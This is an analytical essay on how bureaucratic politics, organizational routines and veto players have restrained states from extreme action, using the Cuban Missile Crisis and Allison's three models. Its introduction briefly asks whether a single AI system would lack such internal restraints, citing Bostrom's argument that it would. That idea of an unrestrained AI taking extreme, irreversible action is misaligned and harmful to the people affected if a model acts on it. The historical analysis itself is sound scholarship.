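# Bureaucratic politics and veto players as restraints on extreme state action, and whether one AI system could contain them

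## Why states with the means for extreme action have held back

Governments have sometimes held back from doing enormous harm to a rival even though they had the means and some of their officials wanted to use them. Political scientists explain this in several ways. Some explanations start from divisions within the state. Ministries, armed services, legislatures and individual officials want different things, and their routines, vetoes and fear of losing office can block what some of them want. Other explanations do not depend on these divisions. The state may have lacked the means after all or feared retaliation, or its leaders may have thought the act wrong.

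Two American cases show why this restraint is puzzling. From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not use them to fight a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. In October 1962, when the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, the United States had the larger nuclear arsenal and overwhelming forces nearby. Most of President John F. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to attack the island, but he ordered a naval blockade.

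Here, an extreme action means a step that a state could take, that some of its officials favour, and that would cause very large, hard-to-reverse harm, such as a first nuclear strike or a preventive war. An attack on Cuba counts mainly because it might have started a wider war. Restraint means whatever prevented an extreme action that someone with influence wanted.

The question of why states held back has also come up in the study of artificial intelligence. If internal divisions restrained them, an undivided agent might lack that restraint, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a single AI system would. But an undivided agent can have fear and scruples, so it could still be restrained if those were what held states back.

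### One player or several

Newspapers and historians commonly write as though a country were a person: Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. The political scientist Graham Allison gave this habit a precise form. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, called it Model I, or the rational policy model; the usual name today is the rational actor model. The agent is the nation. It has one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives and a single estimate of what would follow from each alternative, and it picks the alternative whose consequences rank highest by its goals. In the notation of decision theory, the nation chooses the act *a* that maximises

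U(a) = Σ p(o | a) · v(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, p(o | a) is the probability the nation gives to an outcome if it does *a*, and v(o) is the value it puts on that outcome. Allison stated the model in words, and remarked that analysts rarely write out a utility function.

An act becomes less likely when the harm a state expects from it rises or its chance of success falls. Deterrence is the best-known application. If a country could still strike back after being attacked, a would-be attacker has to expect probable and ruinous retaliation, which makes attacking worse than waiting. Allison took the clearest statement of this from the economist Thomas Schelling, who added that equal numbers of weapons do not make peace stable, because each side still has a reason to attack first if a first strike could destroy the other's arsenal.

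An analyst who uses Model I reasons backwards from an act to the goal that would have made it sensible. When done carefully, this can rule out some explanations. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two RAND specialists on the Soviet Union, rejected the idea that Moscow put missiles in Cuba to probe American intentions, because the Soviets were also installing a longer-range type that was more expensive and easier to see than a probe required. A Model I explanation of restraint is easy to produce, because an act that never took place leaves much less detail to check, and an analyst can nearly always find some drawback that would have made it unwise.

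Allison illustrates his alternative with a chess game. Someone who sees only the moves, on a screen, will assume that one player is making them and trying to win. After several games, the watcher may begin to doubt this. If the king's rook, the bishop and their pawns attack repeatedly according to the same fixed plan, a loose alliance of organizations may seem to be moving the pieces, each handling its own set by routine. The organizational process model (Model II) explains state action in this way, as the output of large organizations following established routines. If a black rook makes a move that helps to lose a black knight and gains nothing comparable for black, but leaves the rook as principal guardian of the "palace" on its side of the board, several players with different aims may seem to be sharing the pieces and bargaining over each move. The governmental politics model (Model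 III, or bureaucratic politics) explains state action as the result of such bargaining among officials with different positions and aims. In either model, an attack can fail to happen without anyone having judged, on behalf of the whole country, that it was a bad idea.

Allison tested all three models on the missile crisis because it seemed to be the case most favorable to Model I, with a small group of men deciding under an ultimate threat to the nation. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian, likewise says that the White House and the Kremlin managed the crisis with relatively little input from their bureaucracies. If divisions within government mattered even then, they probably matter more in ordinary policy.

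### The Cuban Missile Crisis, 14 to 28 October 1962

Allison (1969), in the journal version of *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, put the possible death toll of the crisis at 100 million Americans, over 100 million Russians and millions of Europeans, and cited Kennedy's estimate of the odds of disaster as "between 1 out of 3 and even". Nobody in Washington could establish whether nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. Chang and Kornbluh (1998), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, give a figure of twenty warheads, from Soviet sources; Time gives 162.

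Kennedy took most of his advice from the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, a group of some fourteen people he convened on 16 October. They included his brother Robert Kennedy, the attorney general;FDefense Secretary Robert McNamara; Secretary of State Dean Rusk; Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon; National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy; CIA director John McCone; and Llewellyn Thompson, the group's specialist on the Soviet Union. Dean Acheson, Truman's former secretary of state, joined the discussions on the second day. General Maxwell Taylor sat on the ExComm as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The other chiefs were Curtis LeMay of the Air Force, George Anderson of the Navy, Earle Wheeler of the Army and David Shoup of the Marine Corps. On the other side were the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev, his foreign minister Andrei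 Gromyko, his ambassador in Washington Anatoly Dobrynin, and Fidel Castro in Havana.

Accounts divide up the options differently. The JFK Library lists two for the first day, an air strike with invasion or a naval quarantine backed by threats. Allison lists six, in a narrative that he wrote to show what a typical Model I explanation looks like:

- Do nothing, since the United States had long lived within range of Soviet missiles.
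- Apply diplomatic pressure, through the United Nations or directly on Khrushchev. The Soviet Union could veto any action in the Security Council, and the missiles would become operational while diplomats argued. A trade for the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy might persuade allies that Washington would sacrifice their security for its own.
- Approach Castro in secret and try to split him from Moscow. The missiles, however, belonged to the Soviet Union and Soviet troops controlled them.
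- Invade, which would remove both the missiles and Castro but set American soldiers against some 20,000 Soviet troops.
- Bomb the missile sites. A "surgical" strike might miss some of them, and a thorough one would need at least 500 sorties, kill Russians, and invite a reply against Berlin or Turkey.
- Blockade the island. This would do nothing about the missiles already there, but it was a middle course, it played to American naval strength, and it left Khrushchev to choose the next step.

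The account below follows Chang and Kornbluh and, for the opening flight and the settlement, the State Department's Office of the Historian. DEFCON is the American scale of military alert, which runs from 5 (normal peacetime) to 1 (full war footing).

| October 1962 | Events |
|---|---|
| 14 | An American U-2 reconnaissance plane photographs missile sites in Cuba. |
| 15 | Analysts identify the missiles. Bundy hears in the evening and waits until morning to tell the president. |
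| 16 | The ExComm meets twice. Early discussion leans towards some form of military action. |
| 17 | McNamara becomes the strongest advocate of a blockade. Acheson leads its critics. |
| 18 | The Joint Chiefs recommend an air strike on the missiles and other key bases. Gromyko assures Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba is defensive; Kennedy does not disclose what he knows. Most of the ExComm favours a blockade by evening, then the consensus breaks down. |
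| 19 | The chiefs put their case to Kennedy in person. The ExComm splits into working groups, one on the blockade and one on the air strike, and supporters of the strike begin to change sides. |
| 20 | Kennedy directs the group to concentrate on the blockade. |
| 21 | Kennedy gives final approval. |
| 22 | Kennedy announces the blockade on television, under the name "quarantine". Most American forces go to DEFCON 3. |
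| 23 | The ExComm agrees that if a missile battery in Cuba shoots down a U-2, American aircraft will destroy the battery. |
| 24 | The quarantine takes effect. Sixteen of nineteen Soviet ships bound for Cuba turn back. The Strategic Air Command goes to DEFCON 2 for the first time. |
| 25 | The Navy lets a Soviet tanker through. McCone reports that some of the missiles are operational. |
| 26 | Kennedy tells the ExComm that only an invasion or a trade will remove the missiles. A private letter from Khrushchev proposes a settlement in return for a promise not to invade. |
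| 27 | Khrushchev publicly demands the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey as well. Soviet officers in Cuba, acting on their own decision, shoot down a U-2 and kill its pilot. Kennedy answers the first letter. Robert Kennedy tells Dobrynin privately that the Jupiters will go. |
| 28 | Khrushchev announces that the Soviet Union will dismantle the missiles and take them home. |

### What counts as restraint

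Several people argued against attacking Cuba and no attack took place, but that does not yet show that their arguments prevented it. To credit division inside the state, one has to show three things:

1. Someone with influence wanted the extreme action.
2. Something specific stood in the way: an office, a routine, a veto, a refusal.
3. The action would probably have happened without that obstacle.

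For Cuba the first is easy. Kennedy secretly recorded his meeting with the chiefs on 19 October, and Naftali and Zelikow (2001), in *The Presidential Recordings*, edited the transcript. LeMay told the president that a blockade would lead straight to war and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". The chiefs had agreed beforehand to recommend a massive air strike without warning. The State Department's historians write that all of them wanted an invasion to follow, but the record of the chiefs' own meeting that morning points to a split. According to the *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Army, Air Force and Navy chiefs said yes and Taylor would go no further than preparing for it. (The typed copy reads "Trade Cuba?", almost certainly a slip for "Invade".)

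Showing that divisions within the government restrained the United States in the Cuban missile crisis is harder than it looks, because the obvious obstacle to an attack was Kennedy himself. A president who rejects his generals' plan because he finds it unwise is behaving much as Model I, which treats the state as a single rational actor, would predict. Division contributed to the restraint only if other people's positions or arguments influenced him, or would have constrained him had he favored the plan.

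Lack of means, fear of retaliation and moral aversion could each hold back a state with a single decision-maker, so researchers need to rule them out before attributing a state's restraint to bureaucratic politics or veto players.

The United States had the means to attack Cuba in 1962. Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, count some 100,000 troops and more than 500 combat aircraft rushed to Florida, and by 26 October the air plan called for 1,190 bombing sorties on the first day. But the Air Force could not offer a small, clean strike. McNamara reported on 17 October that the chiefs thought one impractical. Four days later, General Walter Sweeney of the Tactical Air Command told Kennedy that even several hundred sorties would be guaranteed to destroy only 90 per cent of the missiles, though Kennedy had already approved the quarantine by then. Limited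 means can explain why nobody ordered a small, clean strike, but not why nobody ordered the large one that the chiefs proposed.

Fear of retaliation is a much stronger candidate. Kennedy told the chiefs that if he bombed Cuba, the Soviets would at some point take Berlin by force, leaving him only the choice "to fire nuclear weapons—which is a hell of an alternative". An intelligence estimate of the same day warned that military action against Cuba could escalate to general war. LeMay expected no reprisal, provided Washington made clear that it would fight for Berlin, and Taylor expected a limited one. The government therefore lacked the single estimate of consequences that Model I requires, and it mattered which estimate the president held. Still, Kennedy might well have held off without any advisers if he had the same worry about Berlin.

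The evidence on moral aversion is mixed. During the first day's talk of air strikes, Robert Kennedy passed his brother a note saying, "I now know how Tojo felt when he was planning Pearl Harbor." He later recalled that the ExComm spent more time in its first five days on the morality of a surprise attack than on any other single matter. Acheson told the president that the comparison with Pearl Harbor was silly, but by Chang and Kornbluh's account the moral argument persuaded Dillon to favour the blockade. Robert Kennedy's recollection comes from a participant's memoir, however, and is hard to reconcile with what Taylor told the other chiefs on the afternoon of 19 October. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian notes, Taylor said that Robert Kennedy and Dillon were both on the team arguing for attack, and that Robert Kennedy had asked whether the chiefs would accept a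 24-hour delay to inform allies, to blunt the charge of another Pearl Harbor. That request reflects a concern about attacking without warning, which is compatible with support for bombing. Even where moral aversion did change a vote, as it may have with Dillon, its effect is hard to separate from that of internal division, because one member's objection could affect the decision only through the committee.

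The third requirement concerns an attack that never occurred, but the best evidence, which is in preparations and dates, shows that it was a real possibility throughout. LeMay said that he could attack at dawn on 21 October but would prefer the 23rd. On 20 October McNamara reportedly telephoned the Pentagon to have four squadrons ready in case the president rejected the blockade. On the 27th the chiefs recommended attacking within 36 hours, although *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, records McNamara telling them that he would not have accepted a recommendation to attack "now". The next morning, shortly before the news from Moscow, LeMay still wanted to see the president, because Monday would be the last chance to hit the missiles before they were fully operational, according to notes at the National Security Archive.

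Even so, more than one obstacle may have been sufficient. If worry about Berlin and the opposition of his defense secretary would each have stopped Kennedy, then removing only one changes nothing, and neither meets the third requirement alone. A moment when only one obstacle was at work is more useful, and there was one on 27 October, though it involved a smaller act than the chiefs wanted. The ExComm had agreed four days earlier to destroy any battery that shot down a U-2. When one did, Kennedy called off the reprisal, to reported disbelief in the Pentagon.

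## Organizational routines as a limit on what leaders can order

Kennedy stopped the reprisal of 27 October with one order. Starting an action is often harder, because the people who carry out an order can usually do only what they have trained for. The organizational process model begins with this difficulty. If no part of the government knows how to carry out an extreme action in the form the leader wants, the action may not happen, even if nobody argues against it.

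### Procedures, programs and repertoires

Modern governments face more problems than their leaders can follow, so they split the work among large organizations. In Washington, the State Department handles diplomacy, the Pentagon defence and the CIA much of the intelligence. Allison described the result as a loose alliance of "semi-feudal" bodies that leaders can disturb but cannot really control.

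Each of these bodies has to get hundreds or thousands of people to act together, and does so through standard operating procedures, which are simple rules for recurring tasks. A program is a cluster of rehearsed procedures that produces one particular action, such as fighting an enemy unit, and a repertoire is the set of programs an organization has for one kind of activity. Repertoires are small, and nobody can change a program much in the middle of a situation. Allison compares this to American football, where the quarterback calls a play and the other players run it as they practised it, instead of each doing what he thinks the moment needs. Leaders therefore have few options, sometimes fewer than they realize.

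Allison argued that what an organization does at time *t* will differ only slightly from what it did at *t* − 1, so the best forecast for *t* + 1 is what it is doing at *t*. He illustrated this with an example from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941 the commander of the Pacific Fleet had received a war warning, a report that Japan had changed its codes, and word that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. Yet the Navy did that day what it had done on the 6th, and almost exactly what it had done on the 5th. If the Navy had acted as a single alert mind, we would expect the fleet to have been at sea and aircraft to have been patrolling the island.

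Allison wrote that organizations are "blunt instruments". A plan will probably fail if it needs several of them to act with great precision, or if it gives a unit work far from its usual duties. Organizations also have their own aims, and a leader should expect resistance to orders that conflict with those aims. The Air Force, for example, protested against Kennedy's first budget, which raised its funds by about 4 per cent but cut its share of military spending. Franklin Roosevelt compared changing anything in the Navy to punching a feather bed, which ends up just as it was before.

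Routines also affect when leaders learn of a problem. A CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile on 12 September 1962, but the report took nine days to reach headquarters. By then the government's senior intelligence board had concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles on the island. On 4 October officials approved a U-2 flight over western Cuba, but it was delayed ten days, largely because the Air Force and the CIA were disputing who should fly it. They settled on Air Force pilots in CIA aircraft, which the pilots first had to learn to fly. Allison thought this timing mattered a good deal, because pictures from a flight two weeks earlier would have given Kennedy more time and pictures a week later would have given him less.

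### The air strike that looked too large

Allison's main example of a routine acting as a brake is the plan to bomb the missile sites. In his account, most of the ExComm, including Kennedy, at first liked a quick "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. They left the details to the Air Force, which already had contingency plans against Castro and regretted not being able to use them in 1961. Because the Air Force's standard for a good plan was guaranteed success, its planners added storage depots and airports to the targets, along with the artillery facing the American base at Guantanamo as a courtesy to the Navy. The plan grew to as many as 500 sorties, and ExComm members repeatedly said they were bewildered.

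According to Allison, the Air Force never worked out the small strike in detail during the first week. Its estimators dismissed it because the medium-range missiles were "mobile", so only extensive bombing could be sure of hitting them. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days. Officials reclassified the missiles as "movable", and planners drew up a detailed surgical strike, which became an option for the end of that week. Allison concluded that a false estimate had ruled out the course that many of the president's advisers, and the president himself, had first preferred.

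If this is right, the restraint came from the Air Force, which wanted to attack Cuba but planned the attack so thoroughly that it spoiled the only version Kennedy was inclined to order.

The dates are consistent with this reading. Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, points out that in Allison's narrative the news that a strike could not be surgical influenced Kennedy, who had come to favor the blockade by the evening of 18 October. Kennedy also kept returning to the subject. On 20 October he asked General Taylor how many missiles an air attack on Monday could destroy, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026).

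Other documents fit Allison's second model less well. An editors' note in University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* reports that on the first day of the crisis the chiefs agreed they would rather do nothing than bomb only the medium-range missiles. Analysts had identified the missiles only the day before, so the chiefs can hardly have reached that view through a long planning routine. It looks more like a judgment about what was worth doing, and so like a disagreement with some of the civilians, which fits Allison's third model better.

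General Sweeney briefed the president on Sunday 21 October, at the meeting Allison treats as the final test of the surgical strike. Kennedy had already been leaning toward a blockade for at least two days. McCone, in *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19*, put a full strike at 300 to 400 sorties and recorded the limited blockade as the president's tentative decision, although Bundy told the same meeting that he was not sure of the president's state of mind. Allison knew that Kennedy had already made a tentative choice, and presented the Sunday meeting as a last attempt to recover the surgical option.

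The notes of that Sunday, however, suggest that the president was no longer asking for a small strike. Taylor went straight from the White House to the other chiefs, and the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21* include his report. He reported that Sweeney had asked for another 150 aircraft to deal with the missiles and 500 for the whole job, and that Kennedy had answered that if he made the strike he would do the whole job. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* records that those present decided any strike must also hit the airfields and the necessary anti-aircraft missile sites, and agreed that military action must include an invasion and occupation of Cuba. In the official record, published as Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During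 the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), McNamara said that the first landing units could go ashore within seven days of the start of the bombing.

The word "mobile" was only one source of the uncertainty. In the chiefs' notes, the Air Force's figure of 90 per cent covers only the known targets. An undiscovered missile would have survived however well the planners understood the ones in the photographs.

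Kennedy also had reasons for holding back that were unrelated to feasibility. His worry about Berlin and Robert Kennedy's comparison with Pearl Harbor applied to an accurate strike as much as to an inaccurate one. The minutes of 20 October list, as one advantage of a blockade, avoiding a sudden military move that might provoke the Soviet Union and lead to general war. Allison himself gave the moral objection as much prominence as the technical one.

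By the end of the second week, a surgical strike had become available and the missiles were still in Cuba, but Kennedy did not order the strike. This suggests that the Air Force's estimate was not the only thing that had kept him from attacking, although by then some missiles were operational and Khrushchev had offered terms, which may also have affected his decision. The estimate probably weakened the case for bombing in the first few days, when bombing had most support, but there is little evidence that it did more.

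Even in those first days, the estimate could restrain only a leader with certain preferences. Suppose two presidents both like a small strike best, but one's second choice is a blockade and the other's is a large strike. If the planners convince them that a small strike is impossible, the first will order the blockade and the second will order the large strike. Believing that a small strike is impossible restrains only leaders who are unwilling to order a large one. Restraint is also more likely when another organization has a milder program ready, as the Navy did in October 1962 with its detailed plan for a blockade.

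### When routines push towards war

Allison's example from July 1914 has the same structure but the opposite result. Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia. Russia supported Serbia, so Tsar Nicholas II had to decide whether to call up his army. In Allison's account, he had only two options, full mobilization or none. The Russian army could not carry out a partial mobilization. Full mobilization set off processes that led to war, and Allison argued that if the tsar had understood them, he would have known that ordering it meant choosing war.

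Allison described the case in only a few sentences, which simplified the events. Nicholas ordered a partial mobilization on 29 July. The next day his foreign minister and his generals, who feared that a partial call-up would disrupt the full one, persuaded him to order full mobilization. The middle option therefore existed on paper until his advisers used the army's plans to argue against it. The example still shows how the lack of a middle option can make a leader go further than he wished. The Air Force's estimate also removed a middle option, but Kennedy could still choose the blockade.

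Routine also added to the danger during the missile crisis. The second edition of *Essence of Decision* (Allison and Zelikow, 1999), the book that grew out of Allison's article, drew on Kennedy's secret recordings and material from Soviet files. The Navy was tracking several Soviet submarines near the quarantine line. Its practice was to follow an unidentified submarine and keep it submerged until foul air and flat batteries forced it to surface. On the morning of 24 October, McNamara told Kennedy about a new way to speed this up. American ships would signal a submarine to surface by dropping depth charges with so little explosive that they could hit it without damaging it. Washington had sent a description of the procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry only the night before.

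Kennedy did not like it and said he would much rather have the first clash with a merchant ship than with a submarine. McNamara replied that holding back would be extremely dangerous because the Navy might lose a ship, and Kennedy gave way. He apparently did not know that the submarine they were discussing carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Aboard another submarine, B-59, the officers had to decide what the explosions meant.

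This was only partly a matter of routine. Hunting submarines was standard practice, and it brought American destroyers and Soviet crews together in a way that nobody at the White House had planned. The signal itself was an improvisation, and the civilian secretary of defense had ordered it. Allison and Zelikow's clearer examples are things that went ahead because nobody thought to stop them:

- On 26 October Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an intercontinental missile towards a test range in the Pacific, on a schedule that dated from before the crisis. The base had just fitted most of its other test missiles with nuclear warheads. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads but not the schedule could have taken the launch for the start of an attack.
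- On 27 October a U-2 on a routine air-sampling flight from Alaska strayed into Soviet airspace. American fighters took off to protect it, and because of the DEFCON 3 alert they were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles. Each pilot had physical control over firing his own.
- On 28 October a warning centre ran a test tape that simulated a nuclear attack, just as a newly activated radar picked up a satellite. For a short time officers waited for a detonation in Florida.

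No official had decided to take any of these risks. An organization that carries on as usual can restrain a leader who wants something new, but in a crisis it can also make an accident more likely.

### How rigid routines are

How much routines hinder or help a leader depends on how quickly people can change them. In 1968 Allison thought that even a direct order from the president might not be carried out. Kennedy had told the Navy to move the blockade line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. The usual accounts reported that the Navy obeyed under protest, but Allison doubted them. From the place where an American destroyer boarded the freighter *Marucla*, he calculated that the ships were still on the Navy's original arc, 500 miles from Cuba's eastern tip.

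Later evidence suggests otherwise. According to Allison and Zelikow, the original plan was to intercept ships about 800 miles out, beyond the range of the Soviet bombers in Cuba. On the evening of 23 October, Kennedy cut this to 500 miles at the British ambassador's suggestion and over McNamara's objections. Kennedy had therefore asked for the distance that Allison took as a sign of disobedience. Under the original plan, the Navy would probably have tried to stop the *Kimovsk*, which was carrying missiles, soon after dawn on the 24th. Instead, it was still waiting when the ship turned back.

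The most thorough criticism of the model is theoretical. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, accepted that officials often follow simple rules, but described six ways in which such rules can produce complex or unpredictable behaviour. One is that a rule may respond to changing inputs. A player using "tit for tat", a strategy for repeated games, cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move. The same rule therefore looks peaceful against one opponent and hostile against another.

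Another way involves rules that take their own last result as the next input. Bendor and Hammond used a standard example from chaos theory:

x(t + 1) = k · x(t) · (1 − x(t))

With k = 3.7 and a starting value of 0.4, the next values are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913. They keep jumping without settling, although the rule is fixed and involves no chance. An agency whose decisions followed such a rule would obey its precedents exactly, yet yesterday's decision would be a poor guide to today's.

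Their third case is closer to ordinary administration. An official chooses again and again between two options, and leans a little more towards whichever has just worked and a little away from whichever has just failed. If the first succeeds with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the official will in the long run choose the first in a share of cases equal to

(1 − q) / [(1 − p) + (1 − q)]

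With success rates of 80 and 60 per cent, an official who follows habit picks the better option two-thirds of the time. A perfectly rational official who knew the odds would pick it every time, so the habitual official is less predictable here.

The remaining ways involve combinations of rules. Chess has six kinds of piece and a handful of legal moves, yet nobody will ever play every possible game, and a navy has many more procedures than chess has rules. A rule can also generate more rules, as when a department that always gives a tenth of its budget to research keeps producing new weapons, each with its own instructions. And an organization may have so many rules that an outsider cannot tell which one will apply, as with tax codes and legal precedents.

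Bendor and Hammond also thought that Allison had reversed the argument of his own sources. He took much of Model II from Herbert Simon, who saw routines as a way to make up for the limits of individual minds. Organizations can also assign several teams to the same problem. If each of *n* independent teams has probability *p* of solving it in time, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 94 per cent for four teams with even odds. The Navy set competing teams to work on a key part of its Polaris missile for this reason. Organizations looked clumsy in Allison's account because he compared them with the perfectly rational actor of Model I. They would have looked impressive beside officials who had to invent every procedure on the spot. Without routines, Kennedy would not have had the photographs or the blockade.

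These arguments about what could happen weaken the general inference from "this organization runs on routines" to "it cannot do what the leader wants". An organization with a modest repertoire may be able to combine its programs into something new, which may be more destructive than anything it has done before. But Bendor and Hammond did not claim that any real agency follows the chaotic rule, and their paper does not show that the Air Force could have produced a surgical strike by 20 October.

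In another review that year, David Welch reassessed both the organizational process model (Model II) and the governmental politics model, and Hoyt cites him for two criticisms. One is that Allison allows so many influences on officials that nobody can say in advance when their organizations' interests will decide their positions. The other is about the choice of case, since in Allison's own account Kennedy decided on the blockade and the ExComm advised him. The first criticism also applies to Model II, because Allison described its propositions as tendencies that hold "more or less". Such tendencies can explain afterward why an air strike never happened, but they could hardly have ruled one out beforehand.

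Allison and Zelikow conceded part of this in the 1999 edition. They wrote in the preface that new evidence had shown some of the original explanations to be wrong, and that some early criticisms had stood the test of time. They renamed Model II the organizational behavior model and paid more attention to what organizations make possible, so that routines now first enlarge what a government can do and then constrain it. They also addressed the point about combination, writing that organizations facing a new situation seldom build a new program from nothing and more often rearrange pieces of old ones. The historian Barton Bernstein (2000), in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that the revised book did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

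A narrower version of the mechanism survives these criticisms. Routine can hold a leader back even when nobody dissents. The generals may share his aims and every officer may be willing to obey, but the action can still fail to happen because nobody has prepared it in the form he wants. Unlike a veto or a refusal, this restraint doesn't depend on anyone opposing the leader. That also makes it fragile, because nobody defends it for its own sake and it disappears once people learn the new routine.

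In October 1962, organizations sometimes changed their routines very quickly. Kennedy moved the blockade line in an evening, the Navy had its new submarine signal within a day, and the surgical strike was ready about a week after the Air Force had dismissed it. Organizations learn fastest in a crisis, when leaders press them hardest and are also most likely to be discussing an extreme action. Routines change more slowly when no leader is watching them. In August 1962, a B-52 on an Arctic training route flew nearly 500 miles off course towards the Soviet border. The Strategic Air Command took two months to change the route, and by then its bombers had been on alert for several days.

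## Bargaining among officials, and who held back the attack on Cuba

Routines can restrain a leader even when all his officials agree with him. The governmental politics model deals with officials who disagree, and Allison used it to argue that a handful of advisers turned Kennedy away from bombing Cuba in the first week of the crisis. Historians have since studied Kennedy's secret tapes of many of the meetings, and the tapes partly support this argument. In the second week, though, it was mostly Kennedy who held back his advisers.

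### Players, stakes and channels

Allison built the model mainly on the work of Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had studied how American presidents get their way. Its actors are "players in positions", people who matter because of their jobs. He distinguished four kinds in Washington. "Chiefs" are the president and the heads of the main departments, the CIA and the armed services. "Staffers" work directly for a chief. "Indians", in the language of 1968, are the appointees and career officials inside the departments, who frame most problems and push most proposals. "Ad hoc players", such as influential members of Congress, join from outside on particular issues.

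Each player's stakes in a decision include the national interest as he sees it, his organization's interests, programs he has committed himself to, his friends and his own career. His power depends partly on advantages such as formal authority, expertise and outside backing, partly on his skill and willingness to use them, and partly on what the other players believe about him. Players who keep losing get a reputation for it, so players pick fights they expect to win.

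Officials bargain through regular channels, which Allison called circuits. Weapons purchases, for example, go through the annual budget, while the White House, State, Defense, the CIA and the Treasury debate the response to a crisis. The channel largely determines who takes part and which department carries out the decision.

Few officials deal with the whole problem. Each works to a deadline on the part that reaches his desk, then hurries to the next. Government action is therefore often a "resultant", the physics term for the combined effect of forces pulling in different directions, and the outcome may be one that no official sought. Officials who hesitate lose influence, so one who is 51 per cent convinced has to argue as if he were sure.

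The model's best-known proposition is that "where you stand depends on where you sit". In a dispute over the B-36 bomber, Admiral Radford called the plane "a bad gamble with national security", while the Air Force secretary, Stuart Symington, said it could destroy targets that armies might need years to take. Both views were predictable from the men's posts. Allison thought such predictions were highly reliable for "large classes of issues", and he named budgets and procurement. Elsewhere he left room for personality and for the "baggage" of past commitments that people bring to a job.

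### Who can start a nuclear war

Model I analysts explain the absence of nuclear war by arguing that no sane nation would commit suicide. Allison replied that nations had done so before. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor even though Admiral Yamamoto, who designed the attack, predicted six months to a year of victories and had no confidence in the outcome if the war lasted two or three years.

In Allison's model, the probability of a nuclear attack depends mainly on how likely the attacking government's internal politics are to produce one. He asked first whether one individual, a small group (a "minor game") or the central group of leaders has effective power over the decision. Then he asked whether an attack would solve any player's problem, and what series of smaller decisions or what confusion might lead to one.

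He attached no numbers to this, but a simple case shows why the first question matters so much. Suppose that each of *n* officials has probability *p* of wanting an attack, independently of the others. Then

P(all of them want it) = pⁿ

P(at least one wants it) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five officials each have a 10 per cent chance of favouring an attack, the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 if all must agree, a little under 1 per cent if a majority can decide, and 41 per cent if any one of them can act alone. Adding officials makes an attack less likely only if each new one can stop it, and more likely if each can start it. Real officials read the same intelligence and persuade each other, so their decisions are not independent, and requiring agreement protects less than these figures suggest.

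Only Kennedy could order an American attack on Cuba. The Soviet officers who shot down the U-2 on 27 October acted without an order from Moscow, so officials below the top leadership took at least one step towards war on their own.

Allison also expected the two leaders to be more cautious than the people around them. Each lived daily with responsibility for a nuclear holocaust, and would probably see little difference between one million and 100 million dead citizens when deciding whether to run a risk. Each would understand the other's problem better than his own colleagues did, so private communication between them offered the best hope of ending a crisis. The events of 27 October fit this expectation better than his account of the blockade.

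### How advisers produced a blockade, in Allison's account

Even before anyone found the missiles, domestic politics had made it hard for Kennedy to do nothing and had pushed him towards a forceful response. The Republicans had announced that Cuba would be the dominant issue of the 1962 congressional campaign. Kennedy responded in September by distinguishing between defensive and offensive weapons, saying that there were no offensive weapons in Cuba, and promising to act if any appeared. When he learned on 16 October that they had, Allison reports, his first reaction was "He can't do that to me!"

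President Kennedy at first wanted a clean air strike. Allison credits a lucky coincidence of several factors with preventing it, and any one of them might have been essential. McNamara began by arguing that the missiles hardly changed the military balance, since "a missile is a missile" wherever it comes from. Once he understood that the president would insist on strong action, he fell back on a blockade and held to it. Robert Kennedy compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, after which the president could hardly order one without accepting the role his brother had condemned.

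Kennedy then spent Wednesday 17 October campaigning in Connecticut, to avoid alerting the Russians. By the time he got back, Theodore Sorensen, his special counsel and speechwriter, had joined McNamara and Robert Kennedy. These three were the advisers he trusted most. The other side consisted of the chiefs, McCone, Rusk, Acheson and Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense. In Allison's view, who they were mattered more than how they argued. The Air Force's discouraging estimate completed the case against an attack.

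Kennedy still needed the losing side to accept his decision, so he told his brother and Sorensen to pull the group together to avoid delay and dissension. On Saturday 20 October Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, proposed giving up the American base at Guantanamo in exchange for the removal of the Soviet missiles, and suggested the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy as another possible trade. Kennedy refused, and several others attacked Stevenson sharply. Allison speculates that Kennedy had called Stevenson to Washington so that a blockade would look like the middle course.

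His boldest claim is that if the missiles had appeared in April 1961, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen would not have belonged to the group that decided national security questions, the chiefs would have had more influence, and an air strike "would most probably have emerged". If he is right, the restraint depended on those two men taking part in the decision.

Allison drew this story mainly from participants. He quoted with approval an unnamed master of the method who would throw away the official documents if forced to choose between them and a few late, partial interviews. At the time there was little to use besides participants' accounts. But participants have reasons to remember themselves as wise, and historians can now check some of what they said against the tapes.

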